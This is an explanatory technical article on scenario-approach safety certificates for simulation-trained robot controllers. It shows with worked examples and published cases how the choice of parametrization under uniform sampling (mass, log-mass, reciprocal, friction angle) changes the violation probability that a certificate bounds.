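# Why uniform sampling over simulator parameters is not neutral: how the choice of parametrization changes a safety guarantee

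## What does a scenario certificate promise, and about which distribution?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A learned controller is usually a neural network that a training algorithm has adjusted by trial and error. Trial and error on hardware is slow and breaks things, so engineers do much of it in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would move. Before each run, the engineer sets the simulator parameters, which are quantities whose real values nobody knows exactly, such as the mass of the object that a gripper will lift or the friction between the object and the gripper's fingers.

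Engineers commonly choose a range for each parameter and sample from it uniformly, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. The result depends on how they express the parameter, even though uniform sampling looks like a neutral way to handle ignorance. For example, they can describe an unknown mass by its value, its logarithm or its reciprocal, and a distribution that is uniform in one of these parametrizations is not uniform in the others. The choice matters most when engineers use the samples to support a safety guarantee. One widely used guarantee of this kind is the scenario certificate, which comes from a branch of control theory called the scenario approach.

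Random sampling first enters during training, before any guarantee is in question, through a method called domain randomization. A controller is trained in simulation on parameters that the program redraws at random, so that it works across their range. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) describe the usual routine, in which the program draws new masses, geometries or scaling factors for each training episode. An object's mass stays fixed within an episode, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The method began with randomized images. Another survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), describes how Peng and colleagues extended it to the simulator's physics in 2018. They sampled mass, friction, damping and latency, and their controller then pushed objects on a real robot without further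 training.

Uniform ranges remain common. *SimVLA* (2026), a project on mobile robots that handle kitchen objects, draws each simulated object's mass uniformly between 0.1 and 0.5 kg and its static friction coefficient uniformly between 0.2 and 0.6. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) trains a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, drawing each parameter uniformly from an interval around its nominal (design) value. Such training, called domain randomization, minimizes an average cost over the sampling distribution. In classical robust control, controllers are instead designed for the worst case, and Nguyen-Le and Matni observe that domain randomization largely lacks the theoretical guarantees this provides. Any guarantee for the trained controller has to be obtained separately.

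### Testing a finished controller

Once training ends, the controller no longer changes. Leaving aside noise within a run, it either meets its specification or breaks it at each value of the simulator parameters. The values at which it breaks the specification form the failure set, F. Let P be the sampling distribution, the probability distribution from which the test program draws parameters. The violation probability is then

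V = P(F).

If a controller tested over the mass range from *SimVLA* dropped every object heavier than 0.48 kg, the failure set F would be the interval from 0.48 to 0.5 kg, and a uniform distribution P over mass would give V = 0.02/0.4 = 5%. The controller, the specification and the simulated physics determine F, but whoever wrote the test program chose P.

Finding F exactly would take a simulation at every point of the range, but a tester can bound V by sampling. Suppose the controller passes N independent draws from P. If V were larger than some threshold ε, each draw would have had a chance below 1 − ε of passing, and all N together a chance below (1 − ε)^N. The tester therefore picks N large enough to push this last number down to a tolerated level β, which requires

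N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 1% and β = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the test needs 299 draws. After 299 draws without a failure, the tester may state with 95% confidence that V is at most 1%. The imaginary controller that drops heavy objects, whose V is 5%, would pass this test about twice in ten million attempts.

This sample size has been in use for decades. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (Bai, Tempo and Fu, 1998) applied it to control systems with uncertain parameters. It does not grow with the number of parameters, so 299 draws are enough whether there are two parameters or two hundred. It is also small because the certificate covers only the case in which none of the 299 draws fails. Estimating V to within one percentage point, however many draws fail, takes 18,445 draws at the same confidence under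 the Chernoff bound in the same paper, N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²).

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, tested the zero-failure formula on three simulated wheeled robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. They drew starting positions and goals uniformly and chose ε = 2.75% and β = one in a million, for which 496 draws suffice. They ran 500, recorded the lowest safety score, and then drew 20,000 fresh cases, of which 0.13% scored lower. Over 50 repetitions, this share never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots and again 500 draws, it never exceeded 1.46%. The shares stayed below ε in both tests, so the bound held in more dimensions too. But the fresh cases came from the same uniform distribution as the original 500, so the check could not have revealed a badly chosen P. Akella and colleagues interpret their result as a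 bound on the volume of unsafe states and parameters. This is correct for a uniform P and a system without noise, but the volume depends on the coordinates used to measure it.

### Designing a controller from sampled scenarios

The argument so far applies only to a controller fixed before the draws. The scenario approach also covers design. The engineer draws N sets of parameters, called scenarios, and then looks for the controller settings that minimize the objective function while meeting the specification in all N. Passing those N scenarios is no longer evidence by itself, because the engineer selected the settings to pass them.

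Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the theorem that rescues the inference for convex programs. In a convex program the acceptable settings for each scenario form a set without dents or holes (the straight line between two acceptable settings contains only acceptable ones), and the cost is convex as well. Let d be the number of decision variables, that is, of settings the engineer can adjust. If

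N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − β the resulting design has a violation probability of at most ε.

The term d has an intuitive source. In a convex program with d decision variables, at most d of the sampled constraints hold the optimal solution in place, and the engineer could delete any of the others without changing the design. The sample influences the design only through those few scenarios, and the rest serve almost as an independent test. The explicit formula is a simplification of a sharper condition,

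Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of N. For d = 1 only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, and the condition is the one from the zero-failure test.

With ten decision variables, ε = 1% and β = 5%, the explicit formula gives 2,600 scenarios. Reducing β to one in ten billion raises this only to 6,606, because the formula depends on β only through its logarithm. Keeping β at 5% and reducing ε to 0.1% raises it to 25,992. This is why Campi and colleagues treat β as practically zero and ε as the number the designer really chooses.

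The theorem requires convexity only in the decision variables. Garatti and Campi (2013) stress in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* that the cost may depend on the uncertain parameter in any way. An engineer can therefore replace mass with log-mass without violating any of the theorem's assumptions, and nothing in the theorem favors either parametrization.

### What "distribution-free" covers

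Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, still use the same formula for N. They call the bound distribution-free because it holds for any P, without assuming that the uncertainty is, say, Gaussian or bounded. Wooding, Garatti, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a paper on a software toolbox, use a newer version in which the bound on V depends on how many scenarios turn out to determine the solution. This version is also valid for every probability measure. *Scen-Opt* defines P as the measure that governs the sampling process, and the risk of a design as the probability that a new draw from P violates its constraint.

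For any distribution P, if the N scenarios are independent draws from P and N is large enough, a finished controller with P(F) > ε passes all of them with probability at most β. This guarantee is "distribution-free" because P can be any distribution, even one that nobody can write down. But the conclusion holds only for the P that was sampled, and not for some other distribution Q, such as the distribution of masses that the robot will meet at work. Bai and colleagues show how much the answer can depend on this choice. For the same controller, a measure that avoids the failure set gives V = 0, while a measure concentrated on that set gives V = 1. They list this dependence as a drawback of the whole probabilistic approach.

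Not having to model the distribution P is most valuable when the scenarios are data. In Zieglmeier and colleagues' system, the scenarios are prediction errors that the controller recorded while running, so the real process supplied the draws. Even there, the certificate refers to the errors in the stored buffer, and the authors do not claim the theorem for a variant that keeps refreshing the buffer as conditions change. With simulator parameters, a random number generator produces the draws from a distribution that the engineer chose. The engineer therefore knows P, but P may have nothing to do with the real world.

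Both β and ε are defined relative to P, so neither measures doubt about whether P is the right distribution. β covers an unlucky sample. As Campi and colleagues remark, one could in principle draw the same scenario N times and learn next to nothing from it. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, treat V, the share of P that the design leaves uncovered, as a random variable because the design depends on the sample. They class the result among "probably approximately correct" bounds. "Probably" refers to 1 − β, the share of samples for which the bound holds, and "approximately" refers to ε, the share of P that the design may leave uncovered even when the sample is good.

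A failure set can have probability below a small ε and still span a wide range of parameter values. Garatti and Campi consider ten parameters, each between 0 and 1, and the region where all ten lie below one half. This region stretches from a corner of the box to its centre, but its probability under a uniform distribution is 1/2¹⁰, less than 0.1%. A controller that fails everywhere in this region, and nowhere else, therefore satisfies V ≤ 1%. If the ten parameters tend to be low together in reality, for example because one cheap supplier made all the parts, the machine fails often even though the certificate remains true for the uniform distribution.

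Drawing more samples reduces β or ε, which strengthens the statement about P. How much of that statement carries over to Q depends on how the two distributions relate, and draws from P contain no information about that. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) computed a certificate for a learned drone-racing controller from 158 scenarios, with uniformly sampled starting states, ε = 10% and β = 0.1%. They warn that the ε values bound violations under the sampling distributions, not under the distribution of states that arises in flight. Their warning concerns positions and velocities, but it applies equally to masses and friction coefficients.

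### Likelihood or importance

Campi and colleagues allow two interpretations of P. Sometimes P measures how likely the various situations are to occur, and at other times it "simply describes the relative importance we attribute to different uncertainty instances". Garatti and Campi repeated both interpretations four years later. The theorem holds under either, but a uniform P means something different in each case.

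If P is a likelihood, a uniform distribution between 0.1 and 0.5 kg is a factual claim about the objects the robot will lift: a quarter of them weigh between 0.1 and 0.2 kg, and another quarter between 0.4 and 0.5 kg. Weighing a few dozen objects would test this claim. An engineer who had those measurements would sample from them, so one who samples uniformly for lack of data has no evidence for the claim. The likelihood reading is harder to apply when the unknown belongs to a single machine, such as the mass of one robot's arm. That mass has one true value, which is either in the failure set or outside it, so there is no frequency for P to match. P can then only express a degree of belief, and whoever chooses a uniform P has to explain why equal intervals of mass deserve equal belief.

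If P expresses importance, the engineer makes no claim about how often each mass occurs, so measuring masses cannot refute the choice. A uniform P counts every gram of the range equally, and V ≤ 1% then means that the masses at which the controller fails cover at most 4 of the 400 grams. This bound measures coverage, so multiplying it by the number of lifts does not predict the number of drops. The weights still need a justification, which might come from the damage that a dropped object does or from the difficulty of the task. Not knowing the true distribution does not justify them, because it has no bearing on which masses matter. An engineer who cares about ratios, and so gives the doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 kg the same weight as the one from 0.2 to 0.4 kg, would spread the weight evenly over log-mass. The same controller with the same failure set would then generally have a different V.

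## How much does the promise change when mass is replaced by log-mass?

An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A robot arm has to lift objects whose mass m is between 0.5 and 8 kg. Its controller pulls too hard on light objects and flings away any below 1 kg, so the failure set is the interval from 0.5 to 1 kg. If the test program draws m uniformly, the violation probability is this interval's share of the range, 0.5/7.5 ≈ 6.7%.

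If the program draws log-mass uniformly, each doubling of mass has the same probability. The range contains four doublings (0.5 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 kg), and the controller fails only in the first, so V = 25%. The program could also uniformly draw 1/m, the object's acceleration under a force of one newton. This ranges from 0.125 to 2, and the controller fails wherever it exceeds 1, so V = 1/1.875 = 53.3%.

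For a controller that handles light objects well but drops everything above 4 kg, the order reverses, with V at 53.3% for a uniform draw over m, still 25% for log-mass, and 6.7% for 1/m. So none of the three parametrizations is the cautious choice for every controller.

With ε = 10% and β = 5%, the zero-failure formula requires 29 draws. The controller that flings away light objects would pass all 29 about once in seven attempts if the draws were uniform over m, once in 4,200 if they were uniform over log-mass, and once in four billion if they were uniform over 1/m. Its V is at most 10% under the first distribution but not under the other two.

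### The rule for densities

The general rule follows from the fact that a change of parametrization relabels the draws without moving them. Let x be the old parameter with density f, and let u be a new one that always rises or always falls as x rises. The draws that land in a short interval of length du around u are the same draws that landed in the matching interval of x, whose length is |dx/du| du. Both intervals therefore have the same probability, and the density of u is

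g(u) = f(x(u)) · |dx/du|.

Rutgers University's *Notes on probabilistic applications of the change of variables formulas from calculus* (2018) derive the same formula by substitution in an integral. The absolute value makes the formula hold for decreasing functions too, such as 1/m.

If u = ln m, then m = eᵘ and dm/du = m, so a uniform density of 1/7.5 over mass becomes a density of m/7.5 over log-mass. This density is 16 times as high at 8 kg as at 0.5 kg. A uniform draw over log-mass has density 1/(m ln 16) over mass, and a uniform draw over 1/m has density 4/(7.5 m²) over mass. Uniform draws over mass, log-mass and 1/m have densities over mass of 0.13, 0.72 and 2.13 per kg at 0.5 kg, and 0.13, 0.045 and 0.008 per kg at 8 kg.

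Converting a distribution correctly does not change V. If the tester draws mass uniformly and records the draws as log-masses, the failure set still has a probability of 6.7%. V changes when the tester switches to log-mass and declares the distribution uniform again. The two declarations agree only if |dx/du| is constant, meaning the change is linear, as from kilograms to pounds. Physicists face the same conflict. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* calls it disturbing that a physicist who works with the square of a mass may get different limits from one who works with the mass itself, and points out that the two prior densities cannot both be uniform.

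Friction can be parametrized in even more ways than mass. The friction coefficient μ is the largest friction force between two surfaces divided by the force that presses them together. Suppose that a wheeled robot meets floors with μ between 0.2 and 1.2 and that its controller fails below 0.4. Besides μ and its logarithm, an engineer could use the friction angle, arctan μ, which is the tilt at which an object starts to slide. The engineer could also use the stopping distance. Braking at the limit of friction stops the robot in a distance d = v²/(2gμ), where v is the speed and g the acceleration of gravity. Nave's *Stopping Distance for Auto* notes that this distance does not depend on the vehicle's mass. At 10 m/s, it ranges from 4.2 m at μ = 1.2 to 25.5 m at μ = 0.2.

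| Quantity that the program draws uniformly | Range | The controller fails | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient μ | 0.2 to 1.2 | below 0.4 | 20% |
| Friction angle arctan μ | 11.3° to 50.2° | below 21.8° | 27% |
| ln μ | −1.61 to 0.18 | below −0.92 | 38.7% |
| Stopping distance at 10 m/s | 4.2 to 25.5 m | above 12.7 m | 60% |

An engineer could defend each of these choices. The simulator takes the coefficient as input, a tilting board measures the angle, and anyone standing in front of the robot cares about the distance. The 60% does not depend on the speed of 10 m/s, because changing the speed multiplies all the distances by the same factor.

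Researchers use ranges similar to the one in this example. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains humanoid robots with a static friction coefficient drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 1.6. If one of those robots slipped on every floor with a coefficient below 0.4, V would be 7.7% for a uniform draw of the coefficient, 17.2% for a uniform draw of its logarithm and 30.8% for one of its reciprocal.

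### What a bound of 1% leaves open

A tester who wants a strong guarantee will ask for an ε smaller than 10%. Suppose the arm's controller has a violation probability of exactly 1% under a uniform draw over mass. The masses on which it fails then cover a total of 75 grams of the 7.5 kg range, but we can't tell from the 1% where in the range they lie.

If the controller fails between 0.5 and 0.575 kg, its violation probability is ln(1.15)/ln(16) = 5.0% under a uniform draw over log-mass and 13.9% under a uniform draw over 1/m. If it fails in the top 75 grams, from 7.925 to 8 kg, the probabilities are 0.34% and 0.06%. The densities for mass and log-mass are equal near 2.7 kg, so a 75-gram interval there has a probability of about 1% under both. The same certificate in m is therefore compatible with violation probabilities between 0.34% and 5.0% in log-mass, and between 0.06% and 13.9% in 1/m.

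How bad can this get for other ranges? The density ratio provides the answer. Let p be the density of the distribution P that the tester sampled, and q the density of another distribution Q over the same range. The violation probability under Q is the integral of q over the failure set F. Writing q as (q/p) · p and replacing q/p by its largest value C gives

Q(F) ≤ C · P(F).

No smaller constant works for every failure set, because the largest ratio between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event equals the largest ratio between their densities (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*).

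For a range from a to b, let R = b/a. The uniform density is 1/(b − a) and the log-uniform density is 1/(x ln R), so their ratio is (b − a)/(x ln R). It is largest at the lower end, x = a, where it equals

C = (R − 1)/ln R.

A uniform draw over 1/x has the density ab/((b − a)x²). Divided by the uniform density this is ab/x², which is again largest at x = a, and there

C = R.

For the arm, R = 16 gives C = 5.41 for log-mass and C = 16 for 1/m. If the failure probability is at most 1% under uniform sampling in mass, it is therefore at most 5.41% under uniform sampling in log-mass and at most 16% in 1/m. Failure between 0.5 and 0.575 kg has probability 5.0% in log-mass and 13.9% in 1/m, slightly below these limits because the density ratio falls as the mass rises across the interval.

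The constant depends on the direction of the comparison. From log-uniform to uniform in mass, the density ratio is largest at the upper end of the range, where it equals R ln R/(R − 1), or 2.96 for R = 16. The constant is the same from log-uniform to uniform in 1/m. So if V is at most 1% under the log-uniform distribution, it is at most 2.96% under either of the other two.

These constants are finite because all three distributions cover the whole range. In the example by Bai and colleagues, V can jump from 0 to 1 only if the distributions leave out part of the range, so changing from mass to log-mass or 1/m cannot produce that jump.

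Parameter ranges differ widely between training set-ups. *GzDRL* (2026), a framework that connects learning programs to the simulator Gazebo, varies a flying robot's mass by 10% around its nominal value. *TRANSIC* (2024), a project on moving controllers from simulation to real robots, uses a wider range for the mass of objects. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) varies the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by a factor of ten. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot arm pushed a puck without further training, uses the widest ranges of the four.

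| Range relative to the nominal or default value | R | C, uniform to log-uniform | C, uniform to uniform in 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 (mass in *GzDRL*) | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 (object mass in *TRANSIC*) | 3 | 1.82 | 3 |
| 0.3 to 3 (joint stiffness in *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*) | 10 | 3.91 | 10 |
| 0.25 to 4 (link mass in Peng and colleagues) | 16 | 5.41 | 16 |
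| 0.2 to 20 (joint damping in Peng and colleagues) | 100 | 21.5 | 100 |

The choice between a uniform and a log-uniform draw hardly matters when the range is narrow. *TRANSIC* also scales the stiffness of the robot's joints, by log-uniform factors between 1.00 and 1.01. A uniform draw from the same range would change any violation probability by at most about half a percent of its value. The choice matters much more when stiffness ranges from 0.3 to 3 times the default. A uniform draw over that range makes the joint softer than its default in 26% of cases, compared with 52% for a log-uniform draw and 78% for a uniform draw over the reciprocal of stiffness.

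### Many parameters at once

A simulator usually has more than one uncertain parameter, and Peng and colleagues randomized 95. When a program draws the parameters independently, their joint density is the product of the individual densities, so the density ratios multiply. With 20 parameters, each within 10% of its nominal value, the largest density ratio is 1.107²⁰ ≈ 7.7 for a change from uniform to log-uniform sampling, and 1.222²⁰ ≈ 55 for a change from uniform sampling of the parameters to uniform sampling of their reciprocals.

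These factors apply only at the corner of the box where all 20 parameters take their lowest values. Uniform draws almost never come near it, because the probability that every parameter lies in the lowest tenth of its range is 10⁻²⁰. A failure set with a probability of 1% must therefore extend far beyond the corner, into regions where the density ratio is close to one.

The most damaging failure set of a given size contains the points with the highest density ratio, which in this example are those where the product of the 20 parameters is smallest. The logarithm of that product is a sum of 20 independent terms, so it is approximately normal and the calculation is easy. If this worst set has a probability of 1% under the uniform distribution, it has about 1.9% under the log-uniform one and about 3.5% under a uniform draw over the reciprocals. The corner factors of 7.7 and 55 are correct upper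 limits, but at ε = 1% they are far above the largest possible increase.

Real failure sets will rarely have this worst shape. A machine may fail when one parameter is low and another is high, and then the effects of changing the parametrization work against each other. Take two parameters that both run from 0.5 to 8, and a controller that fails when one is below 1 while the other is above 4. V is 3.6% if the program draws both parameters uniformly, 6.3% if it draws their logarithms uniformly, and 3.6% if it draws their reciprocals uniformly. Having the failure depend on only a few parameters also limits the change. If only the mass decides whether the arm drops an object, the other 19 parameters have no effect on V, whatever their distributions. More generally, Van Erven and Harremoës prove that reducing a set of random quantities to some function of them never increases the divergence between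 two distributions, for a family of divergences that includes the logarithm of C.

With wide ranges, however, the worst case is much worse. If 20 parameters each vary by a factor of 16, a failure set with a probability of 1% under the uniform distribution can have a probability of more than 80% under the log-uniform one. Two testers using different distributions could then disagree about whether the same controller almost always works or usually fails. This happens because the two distributions overlap little. In a typical uniform draw, most of the 20 parameters lie above the geometric means of their ranges, while in a typical log-uniform draw only about half do.

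### When a box is no longer a box

So far each new parameter has depended on a single old one. A range then turns into another range, and independent parameters remain independent. Engineers often use combinations of parameters too. The rule for densities still holds in this case, but the derivative gives way to the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a small volume grows or shrinks under the change. In the notation of Stan's *Changes of variables*, a page in the manual of a program for statistical modelling, the density of new parameters y = f(x) is

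p_Y(y) = p_X(f⁻¹(y)) · |det J|,

where J contains the derivatives of every old parameter with respect to every new one.

Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, use the example of a mass on a spring with a damper, where the mass is 1, the stiffness k is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the damping constant c is between 0.3 and 0.9. They compute the average displacement per unit of a slowly varying force, which is close to the average of 1/k. It is 2.31 for a uniform distribution over k and c, and 2.00 for a normal distribution packed tightly around the middle of their ranges. Changing only the parametrization can shift the average further. Between the same limits, the average of 1/k is 2.71 if k is log-uniform and 3.13 if 1/k is uniform.

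Control engineers often describe the same system by its natural frequency and damping ratio. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Natural frequency and damping ratio*, the natural frequency is ω = √(k/m), and the damping ratio is the actual damping divided by the critical damping, ζ = c/(2√(km)). With m = 1, k = ω² and c = 2ζω. The Jacobian determinant is 4ω², so a uniform distribution over k and c gives a density over ω and ζ that is four times as high at the highest frequency as at the lowest.

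In the new coordinates, the region also changes shape, from a box to a curved strip that slopes downward. At the lowest frequency, 0.447, the damping ratio can lie between 0.335 and 1.006. At the highest, 0.894, it can lie only between 0.168 and 0.503. The smallest box that contains the strip runs from 0.447 to 0.894 in frequency and from 0.168 to 1.006 in damping ratio, and the strip fills 55% of it. A program that draws both quantities uniformly from this new box would simulate systems outside the original ranges in 45% of its runs. In the corner with the highest frequency and the highest damping ratio, the damping constant is 1.8, twice the original maximum.

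Suppose the specification requires a damping ratio of at most 0.7, because the system would otherwise respond too slowly. For a uniform draw over the original box of stiffness and damping, V is 7.6%. Drawing uniformly over ω and ζ within the curved strip gives 12.7%, with the same set of possible systems. Drawing uniformly from the new box gives 36.5%. Most of the increase therefore comes from systems that the original test did not include. The constant C cannot bound the increase from 12.7% to 36.5%, because those systems have zero probability under the original distribution.

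Although the program drew k and c independently, ω and ζ are dependent. Someone who learns that ζ exceeds 0.6, for example, can rule out the highest frequencies. Rutgers University works through a similar case, in which two independent uniform variables are transformed into their sum and their ratio. The density of the new variables is a product of one factor for each, but they are dependent because the region they can occupy is not a rectangle. The same holds for ω and ζ. An engineer who draws stiffness and damping independently and one who draws frequency and damping ratio independently therefore make incompatible assumptions about how the parameters are related.

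In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, if the program draws separate factors between 0.3 and 3 for joint stiffness and damping, a joint's damping ratio can range from 0.17 to 5.5 times its default, a factor of about 32.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends using plausible ranges and accounting for dependencies between parameters, and warns that strongly inconsistent combinations can teach a controller the wrong things. For example, a sliding object usually meets less friction than one at rest. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* lists uniform ranges of 0.3 to 1.6 for the static friction coefficient and 0.3 to 1.2 for the dynamic one. If a program drew the two independently, the dynamic coefficient would exceed the static one in 35% of cases.

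### Scoring a controller and training one

The calculations above keep the controller fixed and change only the distribution used to score it. But engineers often train on the same kind of draws that they later use for testing, in which case changing the parametrization also changes the controller. Training optimizes an average over the sampling distribution, as in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so it adjusts the controller with more weight on performance at parameter values where the density is higher.

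Several experiments confirm that the training distribution affects how well a controller performs. *GzDRL* compares two controllers that balance a pendulum on a flying robot. One was trained with fixed parameters, the other with mass, inertia and motor time constants redrawn within 10% of their nominal values every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the first earned an average reward of 440 and the second 643. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing controller succeeded in 89% of trials on the real robot. A controller trained with fixed link masses succeeded in 64%, and one trained with a fixed puck friction in 48%. Each percentage comes from 22 to 28 trials.

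However, a wider distribution does not always help. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), a robot had to push a box while the simulator varied 17 parameters, and all ten controllers trained on a fixed wide distribution failed to learn any meaningful behavior. None of these experiments compares a uniform draw over a parameter with a uniform draw over its logarithm on the same range. They show that the distribution matters, but not how much changing the parametrization alone would affect the results.

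A small calculation can at least separate the two effects. We again use the arm and the range from 0.5 to 8 kg, and we give the controller a single adjustable setting, a mass. The controller applies the force that would hold an object of that mass. If training minimizes the average squared error of this force, the best setting is the mean mass under the sampling distribution, which is 4.25 kg for a uniform draw over mass and 2.71 kg for a uniform draw over log-mass. We also assume that the arm drops an object whose mass differs from the setting by more than 3 kg.

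| Controller | V, uniform in m | V, uniform in log m |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on uniform mass, expects 4.25 kg | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| Trained on uniform log-mass, expects 2.71 kg | 30.6% | 12.2% |

The controller trained on uniform mass drops objects below 1.25 kg and above 7.25 kg. The one trained on uniform log-mass handles every light object but drops everything above 5.71 kg. An engineer who switched both training and testing from mass to log-mass would see V fall from 20.0% to 12.2% and might conclude that the arm was safer. If the engineer had switched only the training, V would have risen to 30.6%.

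## Which parametrizations do published certificates and training set-ups use?

The robot arm and its numbers were invented, but a published example contains an even larger effect. Campi and colleagues illustrate their theorem for convex programs by designing a compensator, a simple controller that counteracts a disturbance. The plant, as control engineers call the system under control, follows the equation

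y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·v(t) + c₁·w(t) + c₂·w(t−1),

where y is the output, v the control input and w a random disturbance that a sensor can measure. The parameter a is the share of the output that carries over from one step to the next. The compensator computes v(t) = k₁·w(t) + k₂·w(t−1), and the designer looks for gains k₁ and k₂ that keep the long-run variance of the output small.

The four plant parameters are uncertain. Campi and colleagues describe all of them through two auxiliary coordinates, u₁ and u₂, which each run from −1/3 to 1/3. The nominal plant lies at u₁ = u₂ = 0, and the formula for a is

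a = 0.45 + 0.5(1 − exp(−8000(u₁² + u₂²))).

So a is 0.45 for the nominal plant and approaches 0.95 away from it. With ε = 1%, β = 10⁻¹⁰ and three decision variables (the two gains and the limit on the variance), the explicit formula requires 5,206 scenarios. Campi and colleagues drew them uniformly over u₁ and u₂. They obtained k₁ = −0.50, k₂ = −0.53 and a variance limit of 1.16, and concluded that the limit holds for "all plants in the uncertainty set" except a fraction of at most 1%.

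That fraction is a share of the square in which u₁ and u₂ lie, and the square represents the plants unevenly. By the formula, a reaches 0.90 at a distance of √(ln 10/8000) ≈ 0.017 from the center. The sides of the square are 0.667 long, so the circle with this radius covers 0.20% of it. The plants inside the circle, with a below 0.90, make up nine tenths of the range of a and include the nominal plant, yet only about 11 of the 5,206 draws would be expected to land among them. In more than 99% of the draws, a lies between 0.949 and 0.95.

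A compensator that failed on every plant with *a* below 0.90, and on no others, would therefore have a violation probability of 0.2%, so the 1% certificate would hold for it. If the program drew *a* uniformly instead, its violation probability would be 90%.

The published compensator does not fail there. Its variance for plants with a below 0.90 is at most about 0.59, half of the guaranteed limit, and Campi and colleagues report no failure among them. The sample also gives some protection beyond the 1% figure, because the design has to meet the limit at every sampled plant, and the chance that all 5,206 uniform draws miss the small circle is about one in 40,000. The 2008 conference version by Campi and colleagues uses the same formula for a but samples only 2,901 plants, the number required by the sharper condition, which raises the chance of missing the circle to about one in 370. A zero-failure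 test of a finished compensator at ε = 1% and β = 5% needs only 299 draws, all of which would miss the circle more than half the time.

Both versions plot a plant with a = 0.33, which the printed formula cannot produce, so the formula may not be exactly the one used. It is probably close, though, because with the published gains it gives a largest variance of about 1.2, and the reported value is 1.16.

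Uniform sampling over u₁ and u₂ would be reasonable if they were physical causes, such as two temperatures, and measurements had shown them to be uniformly distributed. In the example, they only describe a complicated set of plants. A different description of the same set would have given the 1% a different meaning.

In a second case in the 2008 version, the unknown is a disturbance, a sine wave written as α₁ sin(πt/8) + α₂ cos(πt/8). The program draws α₁ and α₂ uniformly between −0.707 and 0.707. An engineer could also describe the wave by its amplitude, which runs from 0 to 1, and its phase. Suppose a controller reached the limit of its motor whenever the amplitude exceeded 0.9. Its violation probability would be 2.1% under the published sampling, within the 5% that Campi and colleagues allow in this example, but 10% if the program drew the amplitude and phase uniformly. All of this increase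 comes from waves outside the original square of coefficients. If the program sampled uniformly in amplitude and phase but kept to that square, the probability would fall to 0.9%.

### When the unknown parameters are probabilities

Certificates for learned policies (the rules by which controllers choose their actions) often concern Markov decision processes, models in which a system moves between states and each action sets the probabilities of the possible next states. In a parametric Markov decision process, those probabilities depend on unknown numbers, such as the chance that wind pushes a drone off course or that a network loses a message. Here, a scenario is one complete set of these numbers. The theorems again hold for any sampling distribution P, but each team has to choose one to obtain numerical results.

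*Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (Liu, Turrini and colleagues, 2023) assumes a uniform distribution over the parameter ranges "unless otherwise specified" and gives no reason alongside the assumption. The paper approximates a complicated function of the parameters, such as the probability of reaching a goal, with a simple polynomial. Its certificate limits the share of the parameter space where the polynomial's error exceeds a stated margin.

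In their introductory example, one transition probability p runs from 0.01 to 0.09. A polynomial that was wrong for all p below 0.0108 would be wrong with probability 1% under a uniform draw over p, 3.5% under a uniform draw over log p, and 8.3% under a uniform draw over 1/p. The quantity 1/p is the average number of attempts until an event with probability p occurs, and someone who studies rare faults may well think in terms of the time between them.

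Unlike a mass, a probability of success also comes with a probability of failure, and the choice between them affects log-uniform sampling. Suppose a radio channel delivers between 75% and 95% of its messages, and therefore loses between 5% and 25%, and a robot fails when the channel loses more than 20%. V is 25% for a uniform draw over either rate, because one rate is a linear function of the other. For a log-uniform draw, V is 27% over the delivery rate and 14% over the loss rate. An instruction to sample a channel's reliability log-uniformly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rate.

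### The same drone under three winds

A drone test in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of P can matter in a realistic model. The drone must carry a payload through a valley without hitting obstacles, and 900 random parameters describe the weather. Badings and colleagues count a day as good if some strategy brings the drone safely to its target with at least 90% probability. In introducing the problem, they suggest requiring at least 90% of days to be good, and they assume that historical weather data supply the distribution.

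The test used three assumed distributions. The first is uniform over the weather conditions in each zone of the valley. In the second, a northward push is twice as likely as a push in any other direction, and in the third, a westward push is. At 99.99% confidence, the share of good days is at least 90.6% under the uniform distribution, 77.0% under the northward one and 76.8% under the westward one.

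These are lower bounds, so the true shares of good days could be higher. But Badings and colleagues also found that at least 16.8% of days are bad for the northward wind and at least 16.9% for the westward wind, so at most about 83% are good in either case. The drone therefore meets the 90% requirement under the uniform distribution but fails it under the other two.

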